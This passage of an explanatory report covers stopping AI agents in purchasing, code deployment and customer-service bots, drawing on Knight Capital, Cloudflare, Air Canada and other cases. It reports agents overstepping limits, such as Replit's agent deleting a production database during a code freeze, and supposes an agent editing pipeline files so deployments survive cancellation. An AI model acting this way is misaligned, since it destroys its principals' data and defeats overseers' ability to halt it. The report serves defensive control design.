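The firm should also test the limits before relying on them. The same documentation defines the maximum price in cents but gives an example of 100.50, which looks like dollars. It gives no unit for the budget. If a developer and a payment provider read the number differently, the limit could be a hundred times too high.

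Stripe, a payment company, offers a more direct way to withdraw permission. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, a shared payment token lets one seller charge up to a set amount before a set time, without seeing the card number. The agent's side can revoke the token at any time, after which the seller can't create a payment with it. The token belongs to a Stripe account, so a responder with access to that account can presumably revoke it without the agent's help. Stripe listed the feature as a private preview, so not every firm can use it.

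Revoking a token doesn't reverse a payment the seller has already taken with it. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* describes a record of how much the seller has captured, which would help a responder separate the orders to cancel from those to refund. Because each token covers one seller and usually one purchase, a runaway agent might leave hundreds of them. The switch has to block new tokens, then revoke the existing ones one by one.

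A firm that issues its own cards through Stripe can also suspend a card's network token, the substitute number that a digital wallet uses in place of the card number. Stripe's *Update a token status* describes this command as an attempt to change the status, so the switch should check that the status has changed.

The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Visa's payment company Cybersource describes a different sequence, in which the agent registers a *purchase intent* and later retrieves the payment credentials for it. The intent can be changed or cancelled, with the agent sending the cancellation request. That suits a customer who has changed their mind, but a firm building a kill switch needs to find out whether another program can send the same request and whether cancelling disables credentials the agent has already retrieved.

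Mastercard says its agentic tokens allow controls on individual transactions, and that the data sent with a purchase includes transaction limits and a period of validity. Its launch example for the Agent Pay programme was a small textile business whose agent pays a foreign supplier with a virtual corporate card token. A firm considering these tokens should ask who can revoke one, how long that takes, and what happens to a charge already authorised.

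One purchase may involve more than one of these schemes. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Stripe has extended its shared tokens to work with Visa's and Mastercard's. A team should test whether revoking either token alone blocks the purchase.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading firms faced the problem of runaway orders long before AI agents existed. Knight Capital was a US broker whose software split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The main account of its failure on 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

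In the days before the failure, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that ran its order router, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. The function used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg. When customers' orders reached the missed server that morning, Power Peg started up and kept sending small orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

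Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight had warnings and limits, but they weren't connected to anything that could stop the router:

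- An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, starting at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but reaching the limit didn't block further orders.
- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitor. It showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.
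- One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies. The router had none.

No one had instructions on when to disconnect the router, either. The technology team tried to find the fault while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. That activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew.

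The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the agency's 2010 market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, have an obviously wrong price or size, or are duplicates. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch, but the SEC found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

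Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. Kill functionality doesn't reverse completed trades. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

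### What a purchasing team can take from trading

A cap offers little protection if it can't block an order, as Knight's $2 million limit showed. A €3,000 budget in a spreadsheet would leave the office-supplies firm with the same problem.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. A purchasing gate can make a similar comparison by checking the agent's orders against the firm's recorded needs. If the stock sheet shows a need for 40 boxes and the agent has already ordered 40, the gate blocks the next order, however small. This check would have stopped Knight's router, but it wouldn't have helped on the morning the stock feed broke, because the feed showed that everything had run out. To catch that error, the gate would need a second figure for comparison, such as last month's consumption.

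Knight's failed repair is a good reason to stop the agent before looking for the cause. The equivalent mistake would be to edit the agent's instructions, or roll back its harness, while it can still place orders. Knight had also missed a chance to review its controls. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could send wrong orders for a different reason.

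The comparison with trading is weaker in other respects. An exchange accepts cancellations in a standard electronic format and answers almost immediately, but a supplier may want an email to a named person, who may not read it before the goods ship. A trading firm also knows which exchanges it is connected to, whereas an agent with a browser can buy from any website that accepts its card.

After the stop, a purchasing firm is usually in a better position than Knight, which was left with billions of dollars in shares whose prices could move against it. Surplus paper loses value slowly, and the office will probably use it. But unlike a finished share trade, a purchase continues after the stop, from authorisation to capture to shipment, and each step makes it more expensive to undo.

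### Twenty agents at $180 an order

Suppose a larger firm runs 20 purchasing agents, and a faulty update makes each of them place three unwanted orders a minute at $180 each:

20 × 3 × $180 = $10,800 a minute

That is one order every second. If stopping the agents takes 10 seconds, including detection, the firm loses $1,800. If it takes 15 minutes, the agents place 900 orders worth $162,000.

A daily limit of $2,000 on each agent's card caps the loss at $40,000. The agents would actually spend $39,600, since eleven orders come to $1,980 and the issuer would decline the twelfth. They would reach their limits in less than four minutes, so the limit makes no difference if the stop takes 10 seconds, but it saves more than $120,000 if the stop takes 15 minutes. A single card with a $40,000 limit for all 20 agents would give the same maximum, but one faulty agent could spend all of it and leave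 the other 19 unable to buy anything.

The limit reduces the spending but not necessarily the number of orders. If the agents keep trying after the issuer starts to decline their charges, suppliers still receive 900 orders, 680 of them unpaid. Some suppliers delete an unpaid order, while others keep it open and try the card again later or send an invoice. The responder has to cancel those orders as well. An hour after the stop, the list might look like this:

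| State of the orders | Orders | Value | What to ask for | Whom to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card declined | 680 | $122,400 | Delete the order; don't retry the card or send an invoice | Supplier |
| Authorised, not captured | 170 | $30,600 | Cancel the order and release the reserved money | Supplier |
| Captured, not shipped | 40 | $7,200 | Cancel the order and refund the payment | Supplier; the firm's accounts department |
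| Shipped | 10 | $1,800 | Accept a return, if the firm doesn't want the goods | Supplier; the firm's warehouse |

The responder should take the order numbers from the gate's log and the card issuer's records, not from the harness, and then check them against each supplier's order book. Each supplier should get a single message that lists all its orders and gives the name and phone number of someone who can answer questions. The message should also include a request to reject any further orders from these agents and to confirm every cancellation in writing.

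The responder should call the suppliers in order of their next dispatch time, not the amount at stake. A $180 order that ships in ten minutes is more urgent than $5,000 of orders that ship tomorrow. The responder should also tell the card issuer to expect refunds and watch for repeated charges. The 20 cards should stay frozen until the suppliers confirm that they have deleted all 680 unpaid orders, because the daily limits reset overnight and a supplier that retries a card the next morning might be paid.

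## Automated code pipelines

After stopping a coding agent, a firm can often restore the old software by itself, whereas undoing a purchasing agent's orders requires its suppliers' help. But the *code pipeline*, the chain of programs that tests new software and installs it on the firm's servers, runs without the agent. If someone kills the agent just after it submits a bad change, the change may still reach customers.

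Agents already start many of these changes. The web hosting company Vercel said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments. Software blogger paddo points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026) that this figure includes previews, so it is weak evidence of what reaches customers.

### From commit to migration

Suppose an online shop's coding agent rewrites the checkout, and the new code charges some customers twice. The agent *commits* the change, saving it to the shared code repository. A reviewer approves it and merges it into the main version. A *runner*, a machine that carries out pipeline jobs, then builds and tests the program. The pipeline stores the finished package, or *artifact*, in a registry, and the shop's servers download and install it. A *migration*, a script that changes the database's structure to suit the new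 code, often runs shortly before or during deployment.

| Stage | What to stop | What may already have spread | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The agent's write access to the repository | Copies on developers' machines; builds that the commit started | Add a commit that undoes the change; revoke any key it contained |
| Review | All merges into the main version | Other work that builds on the change | Undo the merge and update that work |
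| Build | The job, the runner and the triggers for new jobs | Data the build sent out; files it saved for later builds | Delete the files, wipe the runner and revoke the keys it held |
| Artifact | Downloads of the bad package | Copies on servers and customers' computers | Publish a clean version and remove the copies |
| Deployment | The rollout and any new installation | Double charges, confirmation emails, cached pages | Return to the previous version; refund the customers |
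| Migration | The script and the command running inside the database | Changed or deleted data | Finish it, run a tested reverse script or restore a backup |

Review is the easiest place to catch a bad change, but firms can't count on it. An Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". paddo cites data on 22,000 developers showing a 31.3% rise in the number of changes merged without review. During an incident, a repository rule that blocks every merge is safer than asking reviewers to watch for the agent's work.

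An artifact can spread quickly. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes the versions were available, or about 1,000 a minute. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% had no version restriction that would have blocked them.

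A registry can *quarantine* a package, which blocks further downloads but doesn't recall earlier ones. According to PyPI (2026), this kind of malware collects keys from developers' computers, and attackers use those keys to compromise more packages. So anyone who had installed the malware also had to replace their keys.

A firm can quarantine an artifact in its own registry in the same way. It should block the artifact's *digest*, a fingerprint computed from its contents, because someone could publish the same contents under a new version number. The servers should check the digest too, since they may already have a copy of the artifact.

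### What happens after someone clicks Cancel

The most obvious way to stop a pipeline is to cancel the job, but that can take minutes. GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference* gives the sequence for GitHub Actions, the company's pipeline service:

1. The server checks the condition attached to each running job. If a job has the condition `always()`, it continues despite the cancellation.
2. The server sends a cancellation message to the runners of the other jobs.
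3. The server checks the conditions on unfinished steps, and some of those continue too.
4. For each step that has to stop, the runner sends an interrupt signal, like pressing Ctrl-C, and waits 7.5 seconds. It then sends a termination signal and waits another 2.5 seconds. If the step is still running, the runner kills it and the processes it started.
5. After five minutes, the server forcibly ends any job or step that it marked for cancellation and that is still running.

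An ordinary step can therefore run for ten seconds after the message reaches its runner. A job with `always()` never gets marked for cancellation, so the five-minute limit presumably doesn't apply, and the job could run until its own time limit.

Developers use `always()` for cleanup, such as deleting temporary test servers. In *github actions signal handling demo*, an engineer's collection of tests, a cleanup step that would not exit ran for about four minutes before GitHub killed it. Further cancel requests appeared to have no effect. A process that had detached itself from its step kept running after the cancellation.

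GitHub (2023) added a forced cancellation that bypasses these conditions, and tells customers to use it only if normal cancellation fails. A responder can send it from the command line with `gh run cancel --force` (*gh-run-cancel*, 2026). For a harmful deployment, it seems reasonable to cancel normally, then force the cancellation if the job is still running ten seconds later. Forcing it may skip the cleanup, so someone has to check for leftover servers and credentials afterwards.

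Even a forced cancellation stops only the pipeline's job. If the job has already sent the cloud platform a command to install the new version, the platform will continue the installation, much as tools in agent frameworks can finish their work after a reported cancellation. An agent with a suitable token could also restart the deployment, because GitHub's *REST API endpoints for workflow runs* includes a command for running a job again.

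### Freezing the target

A stronger stop is a *deployment freeze*, a ban on installing anything new. Many firms announce one before a holiday and expect everyone to follow it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, according to The Stack. The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands.

To enforce a freeze, the firm needs a rule at the *target* (the servers or cloud platform that receive the software) that rejects every new version, whichever pipeline, person or agent sends it. The rule needs an exception that lets the responder install the previous version, or the freeze will also block the repair. The rule should cover configuration and database changes as well as code. paddo describes several recent outages in which a configuration change or an automated process triggered a hidden software bug.

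A failed deployment freeze led to a second outage at OpenAI on 25 July 2026. A faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT and other services from about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored them by 2:50 by rolling it back. They also tried to block the configuration, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working. An automated deployment then reinstalled the configuration, causing another disruption from 4:24 to 4:58, which a rollback also fixed (OpenAI, 2026). After setting a freeze, a responder should therefore test it by trying to deploy something harmless, such as a relabelled copy of the current version, and checking that the target rejects it.

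Once the rollout has paused, the responder withdraws the deployment credentials from both the agent and the pipeline. If the responder withdraws them first, the platform could continue the rollout on instructions it already has, and the responder could lose a way to stop it.

Deleting a pipeline doesn't disable its credentials. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had removed a vulnerable AI workflow for sorting bug reports but hadn't revoked its publishing token, according to *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*. On 17 February 2026, somebody used the token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed an unrelated program, OpenClaw. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) recounts that this version was available for about eight hours before Cline published a corrected one, deprecated the unauthorized one and revoked the token. Deprecation on npm, the registry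 Cline uses, only displays a warning, so people could still install the unauthorized version.

The responder then disables every trigger for new jobs, including commits, timers and other pipelines, and takes the runners offline. GitHub discards its hosted machines after each job, but a firm that reuses its own runners should wipe them, because a detached process may still be running there.

### Files and backups the agent can't change

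The pipeline's instructions usually sit in the same repository as the code. An agent that can edit them could add `always()` to the deployment job, perhaps to get past an unreliable test, and the deployment would then continue even after someone clicked Cancel. The freeze, the rollout stages and the list of blocked artifacts should therefore be in the target's own settings or in a repository that no agent can write to, so that an agent can propose a release but can't change how fast it spreads. The firm's two-person rule for changing the switch should also cover changes to all three.

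Backups need the same separation, because a single call at PocketOS deleted both the database and the backups. They belong in a separate account that neither the agent nor the pipeline has credentials for, with a minimum retention period that an ordinary administrator can't shorten. Old artifacts also serve as backups, and an agent that clears out the registry to save space might delete the version needed for a rollback.

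### Finishing, rolling back or freezing

Stopping a migration midway can do more damage than the change itself. Suppose the new checkout also splits each customer's address into two database columns, one for the street and one for the city. The script could make this change in two ways.

In the safer version, the script adds the new columns, copies ten million addresses into them and leaves the old column alone until the new software has run for a few weeks. If someone stops the script after six million addresses, the old software still works because its column is intact. The new software can't find an address for four million customers, so the shop goes back to the old software. paddo recommends this order and advises keeping both forms working long enough for the team to reverse the change.

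In the riskier version, the script deletes the old column as soon as it has copied the data. The old software can no longer read addresses, so rolling back to it would break the checkout for everybody.

Rolling back can lose data even with the safer version. If a customer moves and the new software saves the address only in the new columns, the old software will send the next parcel to the old address after a rollback. The new software should also write to the old column until the team deletes it.

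Killing a database migration script may not stop the migration, because the database can keep executing a command after the program that sent it has exited. The responder has to cancel the command in the database itself. Some databases then undo the unfinished change automatically, while others leave part of it in place.

Stopping an infrastructure change partway can cause similar problems. A script that replaces firewall rules might delete the old ones first, and stopping it at that point could cut off every customer. A script that creates servers may be stopped before it records them, so the firm pays for machines nobody knows about. The ten seconds GitHub allows are too short for a cloud operation that takes several minutes.

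Sometimes it's better to let a change finish than to stop it partway. On 12 February 2026, a routine deployment caused the servers handling most of ChatGPT's traffic to reject requests, and successful requests fell by about 35% at the worst point. The problem ended within 20 minutes as the deployment completed and new copies of the service started, according to OpenAI (2026). Freezing that deployment halfway might have prolonged the errors.

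A responder can choose as follows:

- **Finish** if the half-done state is harmful, the remaining steps are short and well understood, and the change itself is sound. A person or a fixed script should do this, not the agent.
- **Roll back** if the previous version works with the database as it is now.
- **Freeze** if nobody yet knows which of these applies and waiting does little harm.

It's hard to work out during an incident whether a migration can be safely stopped, so each migration script should state at the top the last step at which it is safe to stop and what to do after that step.

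### Cloudflare's 25 minutes

Many firms release software in stages, first to a small share of users and then to more. An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, shows what happens when a change skips the stages. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were gradually rolling out a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't cope with the change, so they turned the tool off through a different system, which updates every server within seconds. That triggered an old bug, and customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were affected. Cloudflare (2025) published the times:

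| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change goes out |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers start to reverse the change |
| 09:12 | The reversal has reached the whole network, and the errors end |

Detection took three minutes, finding the cause and deciding what to do took 21, and the reversal took one. A faster switch would have saved at most a minute, whereas a staged release would have exposed far fewer customers throughout the 25 minutes.

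The engineers turned off the tool with a kill switch that Cloudflare built for misbehaving rules. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before. Using a kill switch changes a live system, so it can itself cause an outage.

Cloudflare has since started releasing most configuration changes in stages, and it automatically reverses them if the network's health declines. For some services, free customers get each change first. Where possible, a server that can't read a new configuration keeps using the last one that worked.

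In another outage, at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025, the switch wasn't ready. According to Google's report, quoted in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025), engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but their "red button" for disabling the faulty part was ready only after about 25 minutes and reached all regions by minute 40. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the faulty feature had no *feature flag*, a setting that turns a feature off without a new deployment. A flag might have saved much of the 15 minutes spent preparing the button.

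Both companies' timelines concern ordinary software changes. According to SoftwareSeni's *Amazon's Internal Probe*, four sources told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, made changes that caused an AWS outage in December 2025. That outage was much smaller, and Amazon confirmed that it affected only a cost-reporting service in one region of mainland China.

### A rollout stopped at minute 12

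Suppose the online shop takes 1,000 orders a minute and releases its new checkout in ten-minute stages, to 1%, 5%, 25%, 50% and then 100% of traffic. At minute 12, a responder learns of the double charges and stops the rollout. This prevents the move to 25% at minute 20, but 5% of traffic is still on the bad version and will stay there until someone moves it back. With illustrative times, the full reversal might look like this:

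| Minute | Action | Traffic on the bad version |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Pause the rollout and turn on the freeze | 5% |
| 12:10 | Cancel the pipeline job and disable its triggers | 5% |
| 12:30 | Force the cancellation if the job is still running; withdraw the deployment credentials | 5% |
| 13:00 | Check that the old version works with the current database | 5% |
| 14:00 | Start sending all traffic to the old version | Falling |
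| 15:00 | Confirm that the bad version receives no requests | 0% |
| 16:00 | Quarantine the artifact and remove it from the servers | 0% |
| 18:00 | Test the freeze with a harmless deployment | 0% |
| 20:00 | Check that the 25% stage hasn't started | 0% |
| 60:00 | Finish refunding the double charges | 0% |

The bad version handles about 325 orders: 100 in the first ten minutes, 200 in the next four and about 25 while the traffic moves back. If the shop had released it to everyone at once, an equally fast response would have left about 14,500 orders to check. The response would probably have taken longer, because no servers would still have been running the old version and the shop would have had to reinstall it.

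The 5% should be a fixed group of customers. If the shop assigns each request at random, a customer who visits often will probably get the bad version eventually, even if that version receives only 5% of requests.

Small stages can also be too short to reveal a problem. If the bug double-charges one order in 100, the first stage handles 100 orders and produces one double charge on average. It has a 37% chance of producing none, and a single complaint could easily go unnoticed. If the 1% stage lasted six hours, it would produce about 36 double charges. Vercel spends six hours on each stage, starting at 5% of users, and Amazon takes most of a week to reach all its regions, according to paddo.

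Automatic checks can respond sooner than a person. Stripe's software rolled back 1,100 of the 5,978 releases of its payment systems in one year, paddo reports. Stripe hasn't said how many of those rollbacks were false alarms, but a false alarm does little harm if the old version is still running and the team can try again the same day.

A slow rollout can still miss some faults. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a fix on the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. The release took several weeks and caused no visible problems for more than three months, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). On 12 November, a hidden defect in the fix made servers freeze under heavy load, and many users lost access to their email for almost 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reported that Microsoft's normal rollback tools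 couldn't quickly reverse such an old change. Engineers had to prepare a new update, and each server needed five steps, including two restarts, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). For risky changes, a team should keep the feature flag and a tested rollback method for months after the rollout reaches 100%.

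## Customer-facing bots

Customers keep writing to a company after it stops its bot, whereas a code pipeline can sit idle while engineers repair it. Some customers are mid-conversation, and a few have urgent problems. The bot may also have made promises that the company will have to pay for, even though no money has moved yet.

Suppose the online shop has a customer-service bot with 800 chats open at once, and sends three replies a minute in each. After a change to the bot's instructions, 2% of its replies promise a refund that the shop's rules don't allow:

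800 × 3 × 2% = 48 false promises a minute

If the shop stops the bot within 10 seconds, customers receive about eight of these promises, which would cost €320 to honour at an average of €40 each. If it takes 20 minutes, they receive 960, which would cost €38,400.

### Tools, then replies, then the channel

| Layer | What stops | What still works | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Refunds, discount codes, account changes | The bot's answers to questions | The bot takes wrong actions but gives correct answers |
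| Generated replies | Everything the bot writes or speaks | The chat window, with fixed messages and staff | The answers are wrong, or nobody knows yet what is wrong |
| Channel | The chat window or phone line itself | Other ways to reach the company | Replies still get out, or attackers are flooding the chat |

The gate blocks the tools first because refunds and account changes take effect immediately. Staff need their own access to these tools, as with supplier logins.

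Blocking a chatbot's tools doesn't stop it from making false promises. The owner of a small British business wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked his chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth more than £8,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal article, recounts that the ordering system rejected the discount code the bot had invented. The customer paid a deposit anyway and put the code in the order's comments. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer threatened to sue.

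Blocking a bot's tools may lead it to make more false promises, such as telling customers that a refund is on its way when the refund was blocked. Unless the team has tested the bot with its tools blocked, the command that blocks the tools should also block the bot's replies, whether the stop covers one conversation or every bot. Closing the channel is the last resort, because customers lose their place in the conversation and many will phone instead.

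### A flag checked before each message

To block replies, the shop needs a *server-side flag*, a setting on its own server that controls whether the bot's messages go out. The *sending service*, the program that delivers messages to the customer, checks the flag just before sending each one. If the flag is set, the service discards the bot's text and sends a fixed message instead.

The check has to run on the server because some customers will have an old version of the app, or a chat window that has been open for hours. It also has to run after the model writes the reply. The shop's bot sends 40 replies a second. If each takes five seconds to write, about 200 are being written at any moment, and about four of those contain a false promise. A check made only before the model starts writing would let all four through.

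The flag should cover every source of replies, including old scripts, because cutting off the language model would not stop scripted replies. In early 2026, the Australian supermarket Woolworths' assistant, Olive, puzzled shoppers by talking about its "mother". Those remarks apparently came from scripts people had written years earlier, according to The Conversation's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’*.

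If the sending service can't read the flag, it should fail closed and send the fixed message.

Many bots *stream* their replies, showing the words as the model produces them. The sending service must check the flag before sending each piece of text, or a long reply will continue after the stop. Cutting a reply short can also change its meaning. A customer may see "You can have a full refund" but not the condition "if the box is unopened". The chat window should mark the unfinished reply as withdrawn and show the fixed message below it. It shouldn't delete the text, because the customer may already have read it or taken a screenshot.

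The shop could avoid this problem by holding each reply until it is complete. Customers would wait a few seconds longer, but software could then check the whole reply for amounts and refund promises before anyone saw it.

On phone calls, the text-to-speech program often generates audio faster than the caller hears it, so several seconds of speech may still be queued in the phone system when the model stops. The kill switch has to clear that audio, play a prerecorded message, and transfer the call without hanging up. The log should also record where the speech stopped, so that staff know what the caller heard.

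### Queued emails and callbacks

The bot may have written emails and text messages that another program will send later. That program should also check the flag just before it passes each message to the mail provider. If the provider is already holding messages scheduled for later delivery, the responder has to cancel them there.

Holding queued messages is better than deleting them, because some will be correct and a customer may be waiting for one. Order confirmations and password resets should go through a separate queue that the kill switch doesn't affect, provided the bot can't write to it.

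Callbacks need different treatment because the customer has been promised a call. If the bot makes the calls itself, the responder blocks the dialling program and moves the callback list to staff so that customers still get their calls. Reminders and follow-up messages that run on a timer also need the flag check.

### The safe state

A stopped purchasing agent can leave an order unsent, but a stopped bot has to leave customers with something they can use. A fixed message might read:

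> Our automated assistant is switched off. We have saved your conversation, and a member of staff will continue it. If the assistant mentioned a refund or discount, we will confirm this by email. If your order is unsafe or someone is using your account, press Urgent.

The message shouldn't declare everything in the chat invalid. Most of the bot's refund promises may have been correct, and denying customers a remedy they are entitled to can break the law. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* notes that in Australia, wrongly denying a remedy can count as misleading conduct, and so can promising too generous a refund.

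Staff should receive the full transcript, because a summary written by the faulty model may repeat its mistakes. They should also receive the gate's record of what the bot did, so they can see whether a promised refund went out.

The shop has 30 staff who can each handle four chats, so they can take 120 of the 800 customers, and the other 680 have to wait. If a chat lasts ten minutes, the staff finish 12 a minute, and the last of the 680 waits almost an hour. The bot's 800 chats also lasted ten minutes on average, so about 80 new customers arrive every minute. The queue therefore grows by 68 a minute and won't clear while the bot is off.

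The staff can still handle the urgent cases. If 5% of customers have an urgent case, that is 40 of the 800, plus four more each minute, well within what 30 people can manage. Everyone else should get a form and a realistic reply time, perhaps the next day. Customers should choose the urgent path with a button, because a language model that sorts the messages could fail along with the bot. Some customers will press the button without good reason, so staff need to be able to move them to the ordinary queue.

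The chat window should keep accepting messages during the stop. A customer may be disputing a charge or cancelling a contract, and that message can start a legal deadline even if nobody reads it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns that a company can miss the deadline when a chatbot receives a message but doesn't pass it to the right place.

### Why a second model is a poor fallback

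A firm that stops its own bot may not be able to switch to another company's model, because several providers can be down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI overlapped on 3 September 2026. OpenAI fixed its first fault in about half an hour, while some of SpaceXAI's services were down for about three and a half hours. Cursor, which uses models from several providers, blamed its own disruption on problems at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

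Nobody has confirmed a common cause, and Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. A second vendor would help in most outages that affect a single vendor. It is less useful after a kill, because the replacement would probably work from the same instructions and policy pages. If those caused the false promises, the new model may well make the same promises.

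The fallback should therefore not need a model. A stored message, a phone line and a form that writes to an ordinary database would be enough, and would still work if a provider withdrew its model. The firm should also check what its staff depend on. If their chat software comes from the bot's vendor, closing the firm's account with that vendor could lock staff out and lose the transcripts, so the firm should continuously copy transcripts to its own storage.

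### When a company has to pay for a wrong answer

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had asked the bot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The bot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

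The tribunal treated the answer as *negligent misrepresentation*. A company is liable for this if it owes a customer a duty of care and carelessly gives them false information, and the customer suffers a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the bot was just part of the airline's website. The bot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

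Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare. Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages were for a careless statement rather than a broken contract, but they equaled the discount the bot had led Moffatt to expect.

The decision depended on Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot's false promise and on Air Canada's carelessness. A customer who ignored such a promise would have a much weaker claim. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and a company with good testing records might have defended itself better.

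A Chinese court reached a different result in a case about a general AI assistant. The assistant had invented a university campus, then promised its user, Liang, compensation if the information was wrong. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the AI couldn't make legally binding statements on its own and that the developer hadn't authorised it to speak for the company. The court also gave weight to the developer's disclaimers, City News Service reported. Nobody appealed, and the judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. A shop would find it harder to argue this, because it put the bot on its website to speak to customers for it.

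DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### A clinic takes its bot offline

A German case shows how long a bot can give false answers before anyone switches it off. The judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case, gives the dates but not the hours:

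- 3 April 2025: the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, describes its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but have no such qualification.
- 10 April: the association sends a warning letter. Aesthetify has the bot switched off immediately after receiving it.
- 23 April: Aesthetify admits the error and reports that it has fixed it.

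The switch was apparently quick, but at least seven days passed before anyone used it, and the bot may have been giving the same answer for longer. Aesthetify then added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialist qualifications, and a filter that removed the German word for "specialist" from the bot's replies, which allowed the bot to resume its other work.

The repair didn't protect the company in court. Aesthetify refused to sign a declaration agreeing to pay a penalty if the claims recurred, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the company from making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the easy repair as evidence that Aesthetify controlled the bot enough to be responsible for its answers. It also rejected the argument that customers know AI makes mistakes. The court allowed an appeal, so the ruling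 may not stand, and it concerns misleading advertising, not whether a company must keep a bot's promise. Still, switching off a bot may not settle claims about what it has already told people.

### Finding and correcting the promises

After the stop, the shop has to find the customers who received a false promise. It should search from the last change to the bot's instructions, model or policy pages, since the first complaint may have come much later. It should use the sending service's log, which records what customers received, because the harness's log may include replies that the flag blocked.

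In 20 minutes, the bot sends 48,000 replies. Suppose a search for amounts and words such as "refund" and "money back" finds 3,000 of them. Staff can read those and compare each promise with the refund rules and the gate's record of payments. Some of the other 45,000 replies may promise a refund in words the search didn't cover. If staff read a random 500 of these and find no false promises, the 45,000 could still contain as many as 270, at a 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 50, staff would have to read about 2,700. Another language model could help flag suspicious replies, but staff would still need to check a sample of the ones it didn't flag.

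The shop should first contact customers who haven't acted on the promise yet, because a prompt correction may prevent a loss. Moffatt bought the first ticket on the day of the chat and the second five days later. A correction the next morning would have come before the second purchase, which cost $845.38.

The shop can simply pay small amounts, because an hour of staff time spent disputing a €40 refund probably costs more than the refund. Larger promises need a decision by someone with the authority to pay, and legal advice if the customer has already spent money. The British shop owner cancelled the £8,000 order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid. That was easier because the customer could get the deposit back, whereas Moffatt had already flown.

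Each correction should quote the bot's words, give the correct rule, explain what the shop will do and name a person the customer can reply to. The shop should send it by email as well as in the chat, because the customer may never reopen the chat. The shop has to keep the original transcripts, even if it corrects them on screen, because a customer may dispute what the bot wrote.

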